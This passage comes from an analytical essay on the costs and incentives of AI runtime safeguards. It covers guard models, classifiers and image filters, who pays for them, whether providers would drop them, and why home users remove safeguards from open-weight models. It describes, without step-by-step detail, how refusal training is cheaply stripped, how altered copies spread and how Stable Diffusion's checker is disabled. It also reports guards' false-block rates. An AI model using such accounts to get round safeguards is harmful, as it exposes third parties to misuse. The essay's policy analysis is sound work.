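The false-block figures are imprecise because the test used only 300 harmless prompts. A guard that flags none of them could still block up to 1.3% of harmless prompts in general. That is 26 times the refusal rate of Anthropic's final system, so the test cannot show whether Qwen3Guard-8B would block as few requests as that system in real use. Waibl and colleagues also left out borderline prompts, which they expect would raise the false-block rates.

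Unusual wording makes specialised guards much less reliable. When harmless requests were written in the style of attempts to get around safeguards, specialised guards wrongly blocked a median of 50.4% of them, compared with 14.2% for general models. Lakera Guard detected 95.3% of the harmful requests in this style but also flagged 81.9% of the harmless ones. Waibl and colleagues conclude that the specialised systems react more to a request's form than to its intent.

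The prices depend heavily on how many requests share a GPU. Waibl and colleagues priced the guards they ran themselves by the time each prompt occupied an H100 rented at $2.39 an hour. In a separate run, they used a cheaper GPU and processed up to 512 prompts together (batching), and the price of Qwen3Guard-8B fell from 13 cents to 0.4 cents per 1,000 prompts. The median saving across ten guards was 26-fold, and only a small part of it came from the lower rent.

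### Memory on a home graphics card

The weights of a model take up roughly

memory = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

Developers usually publish weights at 16 bits, or 2 bytes, per parameter. Quantisation stores them less precisely, often at 4 bits, or half a byte. The weights of an assistant with 8 billion parameters therefore take up 16 gigabytes at 16 bits and 4 gigabytes at 4 bits. Adding a guard model of the same size doubles both figures.

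| Models loaded | 16 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 8-billion-parameter assistant | 16 GB | 4 GB |
| Assistant and 8-billion-parameter guard | 32 GB | 8 GB |
| Assistant and 0.6-billion-parameter guard | 17.2 GB | 4.3 GB |

A card with 24 gigabytes, such as the RTX 4090, can hold the assistant at 16 bits with 8 gigabytes left for the conversation, but it cannot also hold the large guard at that precision. At 4 bits, both fit easily. On a card with 8 gigabytes, the assistant at 4 bits takes half the memory, and the large guard takes the other half, leaving none for the conversation. Quantised files are slightly larger than the formula gives because they also store scaling numbers.

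A user with the smaller card can choose a smaller guard. In the BELLS-O test, Qwen3Guard-0.6B detected 2.2 percentage points fewer harmful prompts than the 8-billion-parameter version and flagged 0.7% of harmless ones, while the larger version flagged none. At 4 bits it takes up 0.3 gigabytes. It was no faster when the researchers timed prompts one at a time, so at home its main advantage would be using less memory.

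Quantisation seems to reduce guards' accuracy only slightly. In *OpenGuardrails*, Wang and Li (2025) report that quantising a guard based on a 14-billion-parameter model preserved over 98% of its accuracy on standard tests. Wang works for the company behind the guard, so an independent test would be useful.

The assistant can also act as its own guard if the program asks it to judge each prompt before answering. This needs no second set of weights, but the assistant has to process the prompt twice. A probe requires neither a second model nor a second pass over the prompt. One with 46 × 4,096 weights, as in the Gemma example, takes up less than 0.4 megabytes at 16 bits per weight.

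### Which savings carry over to a downloaded model

Smaller guards, quantisation and probes reduce the cost on any computer. The other savings depend at least partly on a provider's infrastructure.

Batching needs many requests at once. A provider with thousands of users can fill a batch of 512, but a person at home usually sends one prompt and waits for the answer. The 13 cents per 1,000 prompts for Qwen3Guard-8B is therefore a better estimate for home use than the 0.4 cents, although someone who already owns the graphics card pays for electricity instead of rent and also has to wait while the safeguard runs.

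Running a guard while the main model generates its response can hide the guard's delay, but this requires spare computing capacity. A provider can put the guard on a separate GPU. On a single home GPU, the two models share the same processor and memory, so the guard still adds some delay.

A cascade saves computation at home but not memory. In Anthropic's final system, the large classifier runs on only 5.5% of exchanges, so one copy can serve many users. A home user who wants the same protection needs a whole copy, which occupies memory all the time but sits idle for about 19 exchanges out of 20. The user could instead load it only when the probe flags something, but would have to wait each time. A company that hosts an open-weight model for many customers has the same advantages as any other provider.

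The probe is the part of these systems best suited to home use, but someone has to train it for each model. A developer could publish one with the weights and add almost nothing to the download. On its own, it would make more mistakes than the full system. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific questions more often than their separate classifiers did. In a cascade, the larger classifier can overrule many of those flags, but a probe alone would block every harmless question it flagged.

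## Who pays for a safeguard

Whoever runs the hardware pays first for a runtime safeguard, but often passes the cost on. Runware runs image generators for other businesses and will check finished pictures for adult content if a customer asks. According to Runware's *Image Inference API*, the check adds 0.1 seconds and costs extra. Runware pays for the computation and charges its customer, which may charge its own users more. Those users also wait slightly longer for their pictures.

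Competition affects how much of a safeguard's cost reaches the final customer. Suppose a safeguard adds 5 cents to the cost of a service that sells for $1.00. If every rival runs a similar safeguard, they can all raise their prices, and customers bear most of the 5 cents. If a rival without a safeguard still charges $1.00, the company may have to accept 5 cents less profit on each sale.

How a safeguard is priced also affects how much customers use it. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) models a provider that sells access to a language model to several competing firms. A fee per token makes each extra use more expensive, so the firms use the model less, while a fixed subscription leaves their output unchanged. A guard priced per check works like the fee per token, because the customer saves money each time it skips a check.

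### Developers that host their own models

A developer such as Anthropic pays for the computing power its safeguards use. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei writes that the classifiers blocking help with biological weapons account for nearly 5% of inference costs on some models, which cuts into the company's margins.

A classifier that adds 5% to inference spending reduces profit by less than 5% of revenue, as long as inference costs less than customers pay for it. If a company takes in $100 and spends $50 on inference, that classifier costs $2.50. At 1%, about what Anthropic estimates for its newer system, it would cost 50 cents. Wrongly blocking a request can also lose the company a customer, and the computing bill doesn't include that loss.

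Developers can pass some of the cost of safeguards on to customers. SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models, charges for generating a request even if its system then judges that the request broke the rules. SpaceXAI's *Pricing* also sets a fee of $0.05 for some violations that the system catches before generation. At the listed rates for Grok 4.7, a 1,000-token prompt with a 500-token answer costs half a cent, so the fee is ten times the price of a short exchange. Since SpaceXAI's system decides what counts as a violation, a customer can presumably also be charged the fee for a harmless request that the system misjudges.

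In return, the developer lowers its risk of lawsuits and protects its reputation. Amodei gives a moral reason for bearing the cost, saying Anthropic feels that using the classifiers is the right thing to do. Tsoy gives a commercial reason, which is that a provider can charge more for access to a safer model, even if nobody blames it for accidents. But the provider and its customers bargain over the fee, so the provider collects only part of the value its safety work creates and may invest too little. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) describes a similar arrangement, in which a model's maker and a company that adapts it each pay for their own investment but share the revenue.

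### Companies that host open-weight models

A company that hosts someone else's open-weight model pays the same kinds of cost for a guard as the model's developer. Its position is weaker because other hosts can sell access to the same weights, so hosts differ mainly in price and speed.

Together AI, a large host, has for years let customers choose whether to use a guard. Its *Filter responses of any model with Llama Guard* (2023) announced that customers could add a guard to any of more than 100 open models by setting one parameter. Its *VirtueGuard* (2025) offered a newer guard in the same way.

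The option has since shrunk. Together AI's *Available models*, its current catalogue for servers that customers share, lists 20 chat models and no moderation models. Together AI's entries for *VirtueGuard Text Lite* and *Llama Guard 4 12B* mark both guards as unavailable on those servers. Customers can still send text to a guard hosted elsewhere or instruct one of the chat models to act as a guard. One of those chat models, gpt-oss-120b, did well as a guard in the BELLS-O test. Together AI might also filter some requests without advertising it.

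Image hosts follow the same pattern. Runware's adult-content check is off unless the customer turns it on, and its page *Is there a way to filter out NSFW content?*, updated in March 2026, still describes filtering as something customers configure. Runware also plans to offer the check as a separate model, according to its *Content Safety* page. WaveSpeedAI charges $0.001 per image for its *Content Moderator Image*, and each::labs charges for its image check by the second of GPU time.

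At these four hosts, the customer decides whether to use a guard and pays for it. The guard's price can be high compared with the model's. The table below uses Together AI's prices for generation, its listed price of $0.20 per million tokens for Llama Guard 4, and WaveSpeedAI's price for checking an image. The text examples assume a 1,000-token prompt and a 500-token answer, with the guard reading both once.

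| Model | Price of one use | Price of the check | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b (text) | $0.00045 | $0.0003 | 67% |
| Kimi K3 (text) | $0.0105 | $0.0003 | 3% |
| SDXL (image) | $0.0019 | $0.001 | 53% |
| FLUX.2 dev (image) | $0.0154 | $0.001 | 6% |

The check raises the price of the cheapest models by the largest percentage, so Amodei's figure is a poor guide for a company that hosts small open-weight models, whose customers' bills could rise by half or more. That estimate uses retail prices, however, and a host that ran a smaller guard or a probe for all its customers could do it for much less.

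It is harder to establish whether hosts compete by leaving filters out. We found no survey of filtering by independent hosts. *Ventor-QTest* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) audited third-party hosts of open-weight models, but it tested how faithfully they reproduce a model's normal output, not their filters. The four hosts' documentation does not present the lack of a filter as an advantage, and in 2025 Together AI was promoting its guard as a reason to buy. Services that sell uncensored models do advertise the absence of restrictions, but they serve a separate market.

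An old listing by OpenRouter, which resells access to many companies' models, comes closest to showing such competition. It advertised a "faster endpoint" for Claude 2.0, where Anthropic checked the responses instead of OpenRouter. Customers evidently cared about the delay. But the filtering had only moved from OpenRouter to Anthropic, and Claude is not an open-weight model.

A host probably also gains less from a guard than a developer does. If something goes wrong, the public is likely to see the developer's name on the model and another company's name on the product. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rates 20 ways of monitoring and controlling models in use and finds that 15 rely on technology already in commercial service. Those ratings assume that the company running the model cooperates, but a host with little to gain from a guard may not do so.

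### Businesses that build products

A business that builds a product on a hosted model pays the host's charge for the guard. Its users wait for the check and sometimes have harmless requests blocked. Together AI's 2025 announcement lists a response time of 8 milliseconds for VirtueGuard and a false-positive rate of 5.8%, or 58 of every 1,000 harmless items. Both figures come from the seller, and everyday requests may produce fewer errors than a test set. A business with 1,000 harmless requests a day would still have reason to measure the rate on its own traffic before switching the guard on.

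The business also has the clearest commercial reason to want a safeguard. Tsoy gives the example of a travel agency whose chatbot offers unqualified legal advice when a customer asks about cancelling a booking. This harms the agency's reputation regardless of who trained the model. Together AI also warned businesses about compliance violations and damage to their reputations.

Competition can strengthen this incentive. In Tsoy's model, the provider first decides how much to spend on safety training. It then bargains with each firm over the fee, and the firms decide how much further training to pay for and how much to sell. A firm's cost for each unit it sells is

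c = a + b / N^β

Here N is the effective amount of safety training data, a is the cost that would remain with perfect training, b is the size of the avoidable accident costs, and β sets how quickly more data reduces them. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take sales from its rivals. It counts those sales as a gain, although the industry as a whole gains nothing from them. The firm therefore values a reduction in its costs more highly than a coordinated industry would, by a factor of

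(2 + γ(m − 2)) / (2 − γ)

where m is the number of firms and γ, between 0 and 1, measures how similar their products are. With five firms and γ at 0.5, the factor is 2.3. Competing firms thus spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. More competition does not always mean more safety, because it also reduces the profits that safety work protects.

The result depends on the assumption that firms themselves pay for accidents. Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks, and the model's main measure of welfare leaves out direct harm to consumers. The model also deals with training, which a firm pays for once, whereas a runtime guard costs money at every use. The result fits the travel agency's chatbot well, but it is no reason to feel reassured about a biological attack whose victims never bought anything from the firm.

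### Private users and the cost of an idle guard

Someone who runs a model at home pays for the electricity the guard uses, waits for its checks, gives up memory and puts up with false blocks. That person has no customers to reassure or brand to protect. Some users may still want a guard because they don't want to see certain material or because they share the computer with children, but many gain nothing from it. Nobody else is likely to notice if they leave it out because, as Ansari points out, a home machine with no network supervisor has no shared system that could monitor the model.

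Providers have a further advantage because they can share one guard among many users. The cost of a check is

cost per check = hourly cost of the guard / checks per hour

The company each::labs charges $0.0002475 per second, or about $0.89 an hour, and estimates that each check takes about one second. The table applies that hourly rate to a GPU reserved for the guard. The numbers of checks are illustrative.

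| Use of the guard | Checks per hour | Cost per check |
|---|---|---|
| Busy server | 3,600 | $0.00025 |
| Small business | 60 | $0.015 |
| Machine used now and then | 4 | $0.22 |

The same guard costs 900 times as much per check on the machine that runs four checks an hour, because it sits idle for nearly all of that hour. Batching on the busy server would widen the gap. A home user who already owns a graphics card pays no rent, so for them the 22 cents represents capacity they could have put to other uses, mainly the memory that the guard occupies between checks.

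A home user could use a guard shared with other users by sending each picture to a company such as each::labs. Four checks would cost a tenth of a cent in total, but every picture would leave the user's computer, which defeats much of the purpose of generating it there.

### The people a misused output harms

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people who had no part in the decision that caused it. Pollution is the usual harmful example. If a company saves money by leaving out a safeguard and someone uses its model to hurt a third person, the company keeps the savings even though that person bears the harm.

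Fortune (2026) reported such a case involving the chatbot Grok. Users turned pictures from the X profile of Ashley St. Clair, a conservative commentator, into explicit images of her, including some that she said showed her as a minor. By one researcher's count, 85% of all the images Grok generated were sexualised. Fortune also quotes the objection that limiting the tool to paying users placed an "undue burden" on victims. St. Clair did not choose Grok's safeguards and could not change them. Because Grok is a hosted model, the company that chose them controlled every filter around it.

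The benefit of a guard is also an externality. A filter that blocked those pictures would have protected St. Clair, but she would not have paid for it and might never have known it existed. A company that weighs only its own income and expenses considers her only to the extent that she can sue it or damage its reputation.

### Would rivals drop their guards?

Amodei argues that this problem could spread through competition. He writes that some other AI companies run classifiers and some do not, and that nothing requires any company to keep them. He worries about a prisoner's dilemma, in which companies "defect and lower their costs by removing classifiers". In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting whatever the other side does, but if both defect, both end up worse off than if neither had.

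Amodei is broadly right about the law, at least where rules depend on how much computation went into training a model. Ansari compares the thresholds in the European Union's AI Act, a revoked American executive order and Britain's emerging code, and finds that none imposes an obligation on inference. Waibl and colleagues note that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models lists the systemic risks that safeguards should reduce. That gives developers a reason to have safeguards, but constrains them less than a rule requiring them to keep a particular classifier running would.

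The table below uses illustrative numbers to show how the dilemma could arise between two providers, A and B. Each company makes a profit of 100 if both keep their guards. Dropping a guard saves a company 5 and takes 3 in sales from a rival that still has one, through lower prices and fewer false blocks. Each dropped guard also costs both companies 6, because incidents make the public distrust the whole industry and bring stricter rules. A's profit comes first in each cell.

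| | B keeps its guard | B drops its guard |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps its guard** | 100, 100 | 91, 102 |
| **A drops its guard** | 102, 91 | 93, 93 |

If B keeps its guard, A can raise its profit from 100 to 102 by dropping its own. If B drops its guard, A makes 93 by dropping its own too, but only 91 by keeping it. B faces the same choice, so both drop their guards and each make 93, although each would have made 100 if both had kept them.

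Small changes in the numbers remove the dilemma. If dropping the guard saves 1 instead of 5, a company that drops it ends up 2 worse off whatever its rival does, so both companies keep their guards. They also keep them at a saving of 5 if a company that drops its guard loses more than 2 in additional lawsuits or departing customers.

Without the shared loss of 6, both companies remove their guards and make 105 each, more than they made with the guards. They no longer face a dilemma, because all the harm falls on outsiders. Amodei moves from the prisoner's dilemma to externalities as if they were the same problem, but the difference matters for his suggestion that voluntary industry standards may help. Companies have a selfish reason to agree on a standard when they all suffer from each other's incidents, but not when only outsiders suffer.

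Whether a saving of 1% to 5% outweighs liability and reputation depends mainly on how much the company could lose. Let s be the share of inference spending that a company saves by dropping its guard, r the number of extra serious incidents per dollar of that spending, and L the company's own loss from one incident. Leaving aside gains and losses of customers, dropping the guard pays if

s > r × L

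A company's total spending doesn't affect whether dropping a guard saves it money, because the saving and the number of incidents both grow in proportion to spending. Suppose, for illustration, that dropping guards leads to one extra incident for every $20 billion spent on inference. If dropping the guard saves 5% of that spending, a company comes out ahead as long as an incident would cost it less than $1 billion. If it saves 1%, the limit falls to $200 million. A developer with a valuable name and large business customers could easily lose more than either amount. A small host worth $50 million cannot lose more than it owns, so it would gain by dropping the guard in both cases.

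If the incident did $10 billion of harm across everyone affected, the expected harm would be 50 cents per dollar of inference, while the guard would cost 1 to 5 cents. Society would be better off if even the small host kept the guard, but the host would still save money by dropping it because nearly all of the harm would fall on others.

Dropping a guard would therefore probably save too little to tempt a leading developer. This fits Amodei's account that Anthropic and some of its competitors run classifiers without being required to. His worry seems better founded for companies with less to lose, especially hosts of cheap models, for whom a guard can also add far more than 5% to costs. The probability of an incident is the weakest part of this estimate, because nobody has measured how many serious incidents guards prevent.

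Amodei also has a commercial interest, because he heads a company that sells hosted models and has already paid to develop its classifiers. A rule that made everyone run classifiers would raise his competitors' costs more than his own. His 5% cost figure comes from inside Anthropic, although the company's published research on the overhead of its successive systems makes it plausible. In a footnote, he says Anthropic will keep making its classifiers more efficient and that it may make sense for companies to share such advances, which would work against Anthropic's commercial advantage. A competitor that could run a guard for 1% of its inference costs instead of 5% would have less reason to drop it.

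## Why a person running a downloaded model would remove its safeguards

Private users do not face the lawsuits and lost customers that can persuade a company to keep its guard. The argument that they will remove runtime safeguards goes like this:

1. The user bears the runtime cost.
2. Most of the benefit goes to other people.
3. Removing the safeguard is cheap.
4. Nobody can detect or punish the removal.
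5. Many users will therefore remove it.

Removing safeguards has a precedent in computer security. Herley (2009) argues in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* that people who ignore security advice, such as rules for choosing passwords, are behaving rationally. The advice protects them from mostly small or speculative losses, which don't justify the effort of following it.

Home users of AI models have even less reason to keep a filter on their image generator than to follow good security advice, because the filter mostly protects others, while the advice protects the person who follows it. But ignoring advice takes no effort, whereas users have to remove a safeguard that is on by default.

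### What the user pays

The safeguard uses computing resources on the user's own machine, but the amount may be too small to matter. InvokeAI, a program for generating images at home, lets users run the Stable Diffusion filter on their pictures. According to InvokeAI's *Invisible Watermark and the NSFW Checker*, last updated in 2023, the filter adds about one second per image, and "generally this is not noticeable".

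Some newer safeguards, such as those of Kaippilly Mana and colleagues and of Sakurai and colleagues, add most of their delay to suspicious prompts. The people who would save the most time by removing them are therefore often those who already want forbidden pictures.

The memory a safety filter uses can matter much more than the time it takes. According to InvokeAI, Stable Diffusion 1.5 takes up 3.4 gigabytes and the filter another 1.2, and the filter will not run successfully on graphics cards with less than 6 gigabytes. Someone with a 4-gigabyte card can therefore run the generator only without the filter.

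Better protection can also take longer. Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD) normally steers away from all unwanted content at once, and *When Safety Collides* (2026) shows that combining categories weakens the correction. On one set of sexual prompts, Stable Diffusion 1.5 produced harmful images 67% of the time. SLD reduced this to 3% when it steered away from sexual content alone, but only to 49% when it steered away from every category together. The paper proposes calculating a separate direction for each category and following the one that best matches the prompt. With seven categories, this took 10.3 seconds per image, compared with 4.0 for ordinary SLD, a difference of 105 minutes over 1,000 images.

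### Who benefits

Users get some of the filter's benefit themselves. InvokeAI notes that Stable Diffusion 1.5 occasionally makes sexual images that nobody asked for, and many people would rather not see them. Someone who runs a public image generator without the filter may also break the law in some places.

A language model's refusals can protect a user who does not want protection at the time. In WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), an NPR report, the terrorism researcher Samuel Hunter describes altered models that cheerfully encourage a user's plan to build a bomb. Hunter worries about how this would affect someone with no other social contact. Such a person might see refusals as a nuisance, so the protection gives them little reason to keep the safeguards.

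An adult who lives alone and makes landscape pictures probably gets almost no benefit from the safeguards. The premise therefore holds for many home users, but not for families or businesses.

### How much effort removal takes

Users can turn InvokeAI's filter on or off in the settings, but removing refusal training means altering the model, because the training is part of the weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which the British government commissioned, acknowledges that many users will lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards.

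There is some evidence that difficulty discourages people. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) finds that user-made adult versions of Stable Diffusion are much rarer, relative to other user-made versions, for the 2.x generation, whose developers had filtered adult images out of the training data. Changes in the models' design or in users' preferences may also have contributed.

Removing a model's safeguards has become easier. In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj (2025) describes a team that removed most of the safety training from a 70-billion-parameter model for less than $200, using technology available in 2024. Newer software can do this in a few minutes, according to WYSU. Sokhansanj also notes that such changes have not substantially reduced models' performance on general tasks.

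Most users do not have to alter anything, because they can download a copy that someone else has altered. If the alteration costs A and N people use the copy, the effort per person is

R = A / N + d

where d is the effort of finding and downloading it. If 10,000 people use a copy that cost $200 to make, each one's share is two cents, and downloading it may be no harder than downloading the original.

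Copying also makes it harder to design safeguards that resist alteration. Casper and colleagues write that such safeguards can at best make harmful alterations "sufficiently onerous". If one skilled person can get past a safeguard and share the altered model, the safeguard is inadequate even if it stops nearly everyone else.

### Detection and punishment

Developers cannot monitor private use of an open-weight model, and even the download may leave little record. Sokhansanj points out that when a developer requires a login to download a model, people who re-upload it to Hugging Face might not require one.

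SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* describes a 293-day scan of the internet, run jointly with the company Censys, that found 175,000 publicly accessible computers running open models. A scan like this cannot find a model on a laptop that accepts no outside connections.

The law can still punish someone for what they do with an output, such as publishing a fake nude picture of a neighbour. The threat of punishment deters a person who plans to commit a crime more than one who only wants a faster program. For most private users, the expected penalty for merely removing safeguards is close to zero.

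Companies are easier to hold responsible than individuals, and they seem less likely to offer uncensored models. In October 2025 Sokhansanj found only one uncensored model among the 529 on OpenRouter. Fear of lawsuits could explain this, but so could low demand.

### Default settings

Even if all four premises are true, most people may leave the safeguard in place, because they often keep default settings. A similar choice has been measured among owners of American diesel pickups, who may get better mileage or more power by removing the emissions controls, while everyone else breathes the extra pollution. Removal is illegal, but The Day's *550,000 pickups are cheating on diesel emissions* reports that many retailers openly sell removal devices and often avoid penalties because enforcement agencies have limited resources.

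Based on its investigations, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2021) estimated that more than 550,000 diesel pickups had their emissions controls removed in about a decade, or around 15% of the trucks originally certified with them. The true rate may be higher. In a later EPA podcast (2023), a staff member estimated that it was up to 40% of all diesel trucks, including partly altered ones.

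Most owners thus appear to have kept the controls, despite the incentives the argument describes. Even so, the EPA expected the altered pickups to emit more than 570,000 tons of excess nitrogen oxides over their lifetimes.

Download counts for language models also suggest that most people use the standard version. Sokhansanj counted 43.1 million downloads across 8,608 repositories of apparently uncensored models, while one unaltered model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had 38.4 million. These figures only roughly indicate how many people use each kind, because one person can download a model many times. Sokhansanj's search terms also included "roleplay", which may have brought in models whose makers weren't trying to remove safeguards.

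However, someone who downloads an uncensored model and never changes a setting keeps it uncensored, just as someone who downloads the original keeps its refusals. Models differ greatly in this way from diesel pickups, where each owner has to alter a separate vehicle. People's tendency to keep the defaults can therefore spread the removal of safeguards as well as prevent it, depending on which version they find first.

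Default safeguards are most useful against accidents and impulsive misuse. They do little against the highly motivated malicious users that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* singles out as a concern, because those users will look for an altered copy of the model or make one.

### A decision rule

The user's costs and benefits can be combined in one inequality. Over n uses, removing a safeguard pays if

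n × (c + f × v + b) > R + n × s + L

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| c | Runtime cost per use |
| f | Share of uses in which the safeguard wrongly blocks something harmless |
| v | Value of an output lost in this way |
| b | Value per use, on average, of forbidden outputs the user wants |
| R | One-off effort of removal |
| s | The user's own benefit from the safeguard per use |
| L | Expected penalty, meaning its size multiplied by its probability |

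Every term except n and f has to be in the same unit, such as money or minutes of the user's time. The user pays R once, but saves c at every use, so removal becomes more attractive the more someone uses the model. Solving for n gives the break-even point:

n > (R + L) / (c + f × v + b − s)

This applies only if c + f × v + b is larger than s. Otherwise the user is better off keeping the safeguard, no matter how often they use the model.

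For example, suppose a program comes with SLD switched on. In the test by Huang and colleagues, SLD added 1.28 seconds per image, or about 21 minutes per 1,000 images. If turning it off takes five minutes and the user cares only about time, doing so saves time overall after about 235 images. If the user first has to spend two hours learning how, that rises to about 5,600 images.

These figures include every second of waiting as lost time, which probably overstates the loss. Someone who answers email while the images generate might consider only a quarter of the wait lost, and would then need to generate about 940 images to recover the five minutes spent on removal. Language model users may not notice the wait at all, even though *ADTGuard* would add about 40 minutes over 1,000 long answers.

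The other terms can easily be larger than c. In the table below, only the 1.28 seconds was measured. The other figures are based on the assumptions that the safeguard spoils 2% of harmless pictures, that each of these takes a minute to replace, and that the user wants a forbidden picture one time in 50 and would spend five minutes to get it.

| Gain from removal | Per image | Over 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|
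| No delay (c) | 1.28 s | 21 min |
| No harmless pictures lost (f × v) | 1.2 s | 20 min |
| Forbidden pictures available (b) | 6 s | 100 min |
| Total | 8.48 s | 141 min |

Avoiding the delay accounts for 15% of what this user gains by removing the safeguards. For someone who never wants a forbidden picture, it accounts for about half, and avoiding false blocks becomes the larger gain once the safeguards wrongly block more than about 2% of pictures.

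### Motives for removing safeguards

Speed and memory mainly motivate people with older graphics cards or many images to make. False blocks can affect anyone, including safety researchers. Schramowski and colleagues, who developed SLD, chose not to use Stable Diffusion's own filter in their evaluation because of its high false-positive rate. Safeguards with fewer false blocks would weaken this motive. *InGuard* (2026) reports 57.5% to 73.5% less disturbance of harmless requests than with an external guard, with similar or better safety.

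Many people want legal outputs that a safeguard blocks. In *Uncensored Models*, Hartford, who makes uncensored language models, gives the example of a novelist whose characters commit rape, torture and murder. Hartford also defends erotic roleplay as a legitimate use and thinks people should be able to ask about dangerous subjects out of curiosity. A filter may not distinguish a novelist's request from a dangerous one, so users and developers can disagree about whether a refusal is a false block.

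Security researchers need models that will discuss attacks. Noam Schwartz, who heads an AI security company, told NPR that people can use unrestricted models to catch criminals and study cybersecurity. Hunter said the police could use them to simulate terrorist attacks. However, a tool that helps a defender test a network may also help an intruder.

Other users object to the politics of refusals. Hartford argues that many open models inherited the values of American popular culture and a progressive bias from ChatGPT because their developers trained them on its answers. He thinks every political and religious group should have a model that suits it, and he wants an unrestricted model to which people can add their own choice of safeguards. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who developed a popular tool for removing refusals, told NPR that a very small group of companies decides what is acceptable.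 He fears that if only the powerful had unrestricted models, those models would entrench their power.

Autonomy is a separate motive because it applies even to a safeguard that makes no mistakes. "It's my computer, it should do what I want," Hartford writes, comparing the model with a toaster, a car, a lighter and a knife. The comparison supports a right to private use better than a right to impose risks on others. American law, for example, does not let car owners remove the emissions controls.

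Some people remove safeguards because they intend to do harm. NPR reports that someone in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an uncensored model to research explosives for an attack, and that users of a crime forum discussed altering a model to make scam calls. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of fake sexual images and videos on the message board 4chan, found that these were made mainly with open models and that one photograph was enough to make someone a target.

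It is hard to say how common each motive is. In *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, 10a Labs (2026) examined 1,643 public software projects that use or recommend uncensored language models. It classified 25% as explicitly malicious and the other 75% as ambiguous, meaning they could serve legitimate or harmful purposes. General chatbots made up 37% of the projects and cybersecurity tools 16%. A language model did the classification, and no human checked it. Because the study covers published software, it leaves out people with no reason to publish a project, such as a novelist using an uncensored model, and can't show what share of private users have bad intentions.

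### Two cases that isolate runtime cost

Refusal training adds no step at inference, so c is zero, and removing it saves neither memory nor computation. People still remove it on a large scale. 10a Labs found thousands of language models on Hugging Face whose weights had been altered to reduce refusals, and it did not count changes to external filters. A safeguard therefore doesn't have to use extra memory or computation for people to remove it. False blocks, the wish for forbidden outputs, and objections to the restrictions themselves are reason enough.

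A school that uses an image generator in class has the opposite priorities. Suppose that without a filter, one picture in 1,000 would be unexpectedly explicit, and dealing with the complaints would take eight hours. The filter then saves the school 480 minutes per 1,000 pictures. With the same delay and false blocks as in the table above, it takes up 41 minutes of the school's time. The school keeps the filter even though it is slow, and a shop that prints customers' designs might do the same.

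Real operators make similar choices. Replicate, a company that hosts open-weight models, turns on a safety checker for pictures generated on its website with the SDXL and Flux base models. It acknowledges in *Safety checking* that the checker can be too restrictive. ComfyDeploy's *How ComfyUI-safety-checker works in ComfyUI* describes an add-on that brings the Stable Diffusion filter into ComfyUI, another image program. Installing the add-on takes extra work and makes the user's own program slower. Added runtime is therefore not enough to make people remove a safeguard either.

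### How much runtime cost can explain

Runtime cost could still decide the matter for some people. It does so only if they would keep the safeguard without the delay but remove it because of the delay:

n × (f × v + b) ≤ R + n × s + L < n × (c + f × v + b)

This range is n × c wide, which is 21 minutes for SLD and 1,000 images. The delay changes the decision only for users whose reasons to keep the safeguard outweigh their other reasons to remove it by less than 21 minutes' worth of effort. The user in the table would gain 120 minutes even without the time saving, so they would remove a safeguard that takes five minutes to turn off no matter how fast it ran.

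Over 100,000 images, SLD's delay adds up to nearly 36 hours, which could persuade someone with no interest in forbidden pictures to remove the safeguard. If a graphics card is too small to hold both the filter and the generator, lack of memory alone could be reason enough to remove the filter. Delay and memory use can therefore explain why some people, mostly heavy users and owners of small cards, remove image filters, but not why people remove refusal training.

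Download counts cannot show whether people remove safeguards to save time or to avoid false blocks, because they do not record why anyone chose a model. The makers of an image program could test this by giving some users a faster filter that blocks exactly the same pictures, and others a filter that is just as slow as the current one but makes fewer mistakes. Users would leave the faster filter on more often if speed were their main motive, and the more accurate one if false blocks mattered more.

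With users' consent, a program could also record when they turn the filter off and how much memory their card has. A sharp rise in removal on cards with less than 6 gigabytes would suggest that memory was the reason. Users who turned the filter off just after it hid a harmless picture would probably be reacting to false blocks. The program could also record what kinds of pictures people made before and after removing the filter, since someone who removed it for speed should keep making the same kinds. People who wanted forbidden pictures would be the least likely to agree to such a study, so it would probably overstate the importance of speed.

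## Evidence from image model communities

Without such an experiment, the best evidence about motives is what people wrote when they removed a filter or left one out. The longest record is about Stable Diffusion, because programmers were already discussing its safety filter on public forums in autumn 2022.

### Reasons for removing the first filter

Many programmers run Stable Diffusion through Diffusers, a free software library from Hugging Face that applies the filter by default. Version 0.5.1 added a simple option to load the model without the filter. The programmer who announced this in *Lesson 9 official topic*, a forum thread for a fast.ai machine learning course, asked readers to use the option only for experiments and research, and warned that using it in a demo or public service might breach the licence they had accepted. The library did not enforce this limit.

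Some people edited the library's code instead. In *Weird behavior with StableDiffusionSafetyChecker*, a user describes changing a prompt from a toy riding a bicycle to a toy flying a plane. The filter flagged one of the new pictures, and the user disabled the filter. *Turning off the model safety checker*, from the programming textbook publisher Packt, says that false alarms can produce completely black images and that programmers can turn the filter off temporarily during testing. Replicate lets customers who connect their own software disable its checker if it flags safe content.

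Disabling the filter did not always prevent black images. A user in *Lesson 10 official topic* turned it off and still got one, although the adult-content warning disappeared. Something else in the software must have caused it, so people may have wrongly blamed the filter for some faults.

In *Delete safety_checker* on Hugging Face, a user called TheGromch asked for the safety filter to be removed from a community member's published model. The model's files included two copies of the filter's weights in different formats, each about 1.2 gigabytes. Deleting both would have made the full download about 2.4 gigabytes smaller, but TheGromch gave no reason for the request.

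The table adds InvokeAI, the home image program whose documentation warns that the filter does not run properly on small graphics cards.

| Source | Change | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| *Lesson 9 official topic* | Option to load the model without the filter | Experiments and research |
| *Weird behavior with StableDiffusionSafetyChecker* | User disabled the filter | False block |
| Packt | Textbook covers disabling it | False blocks, black images |
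| Replicate | Some customers can disable it | False blocks |
| TheGromch | Request to delete it | None |
| InvokeAI | Users can switch it off | Too little memory on some cards |

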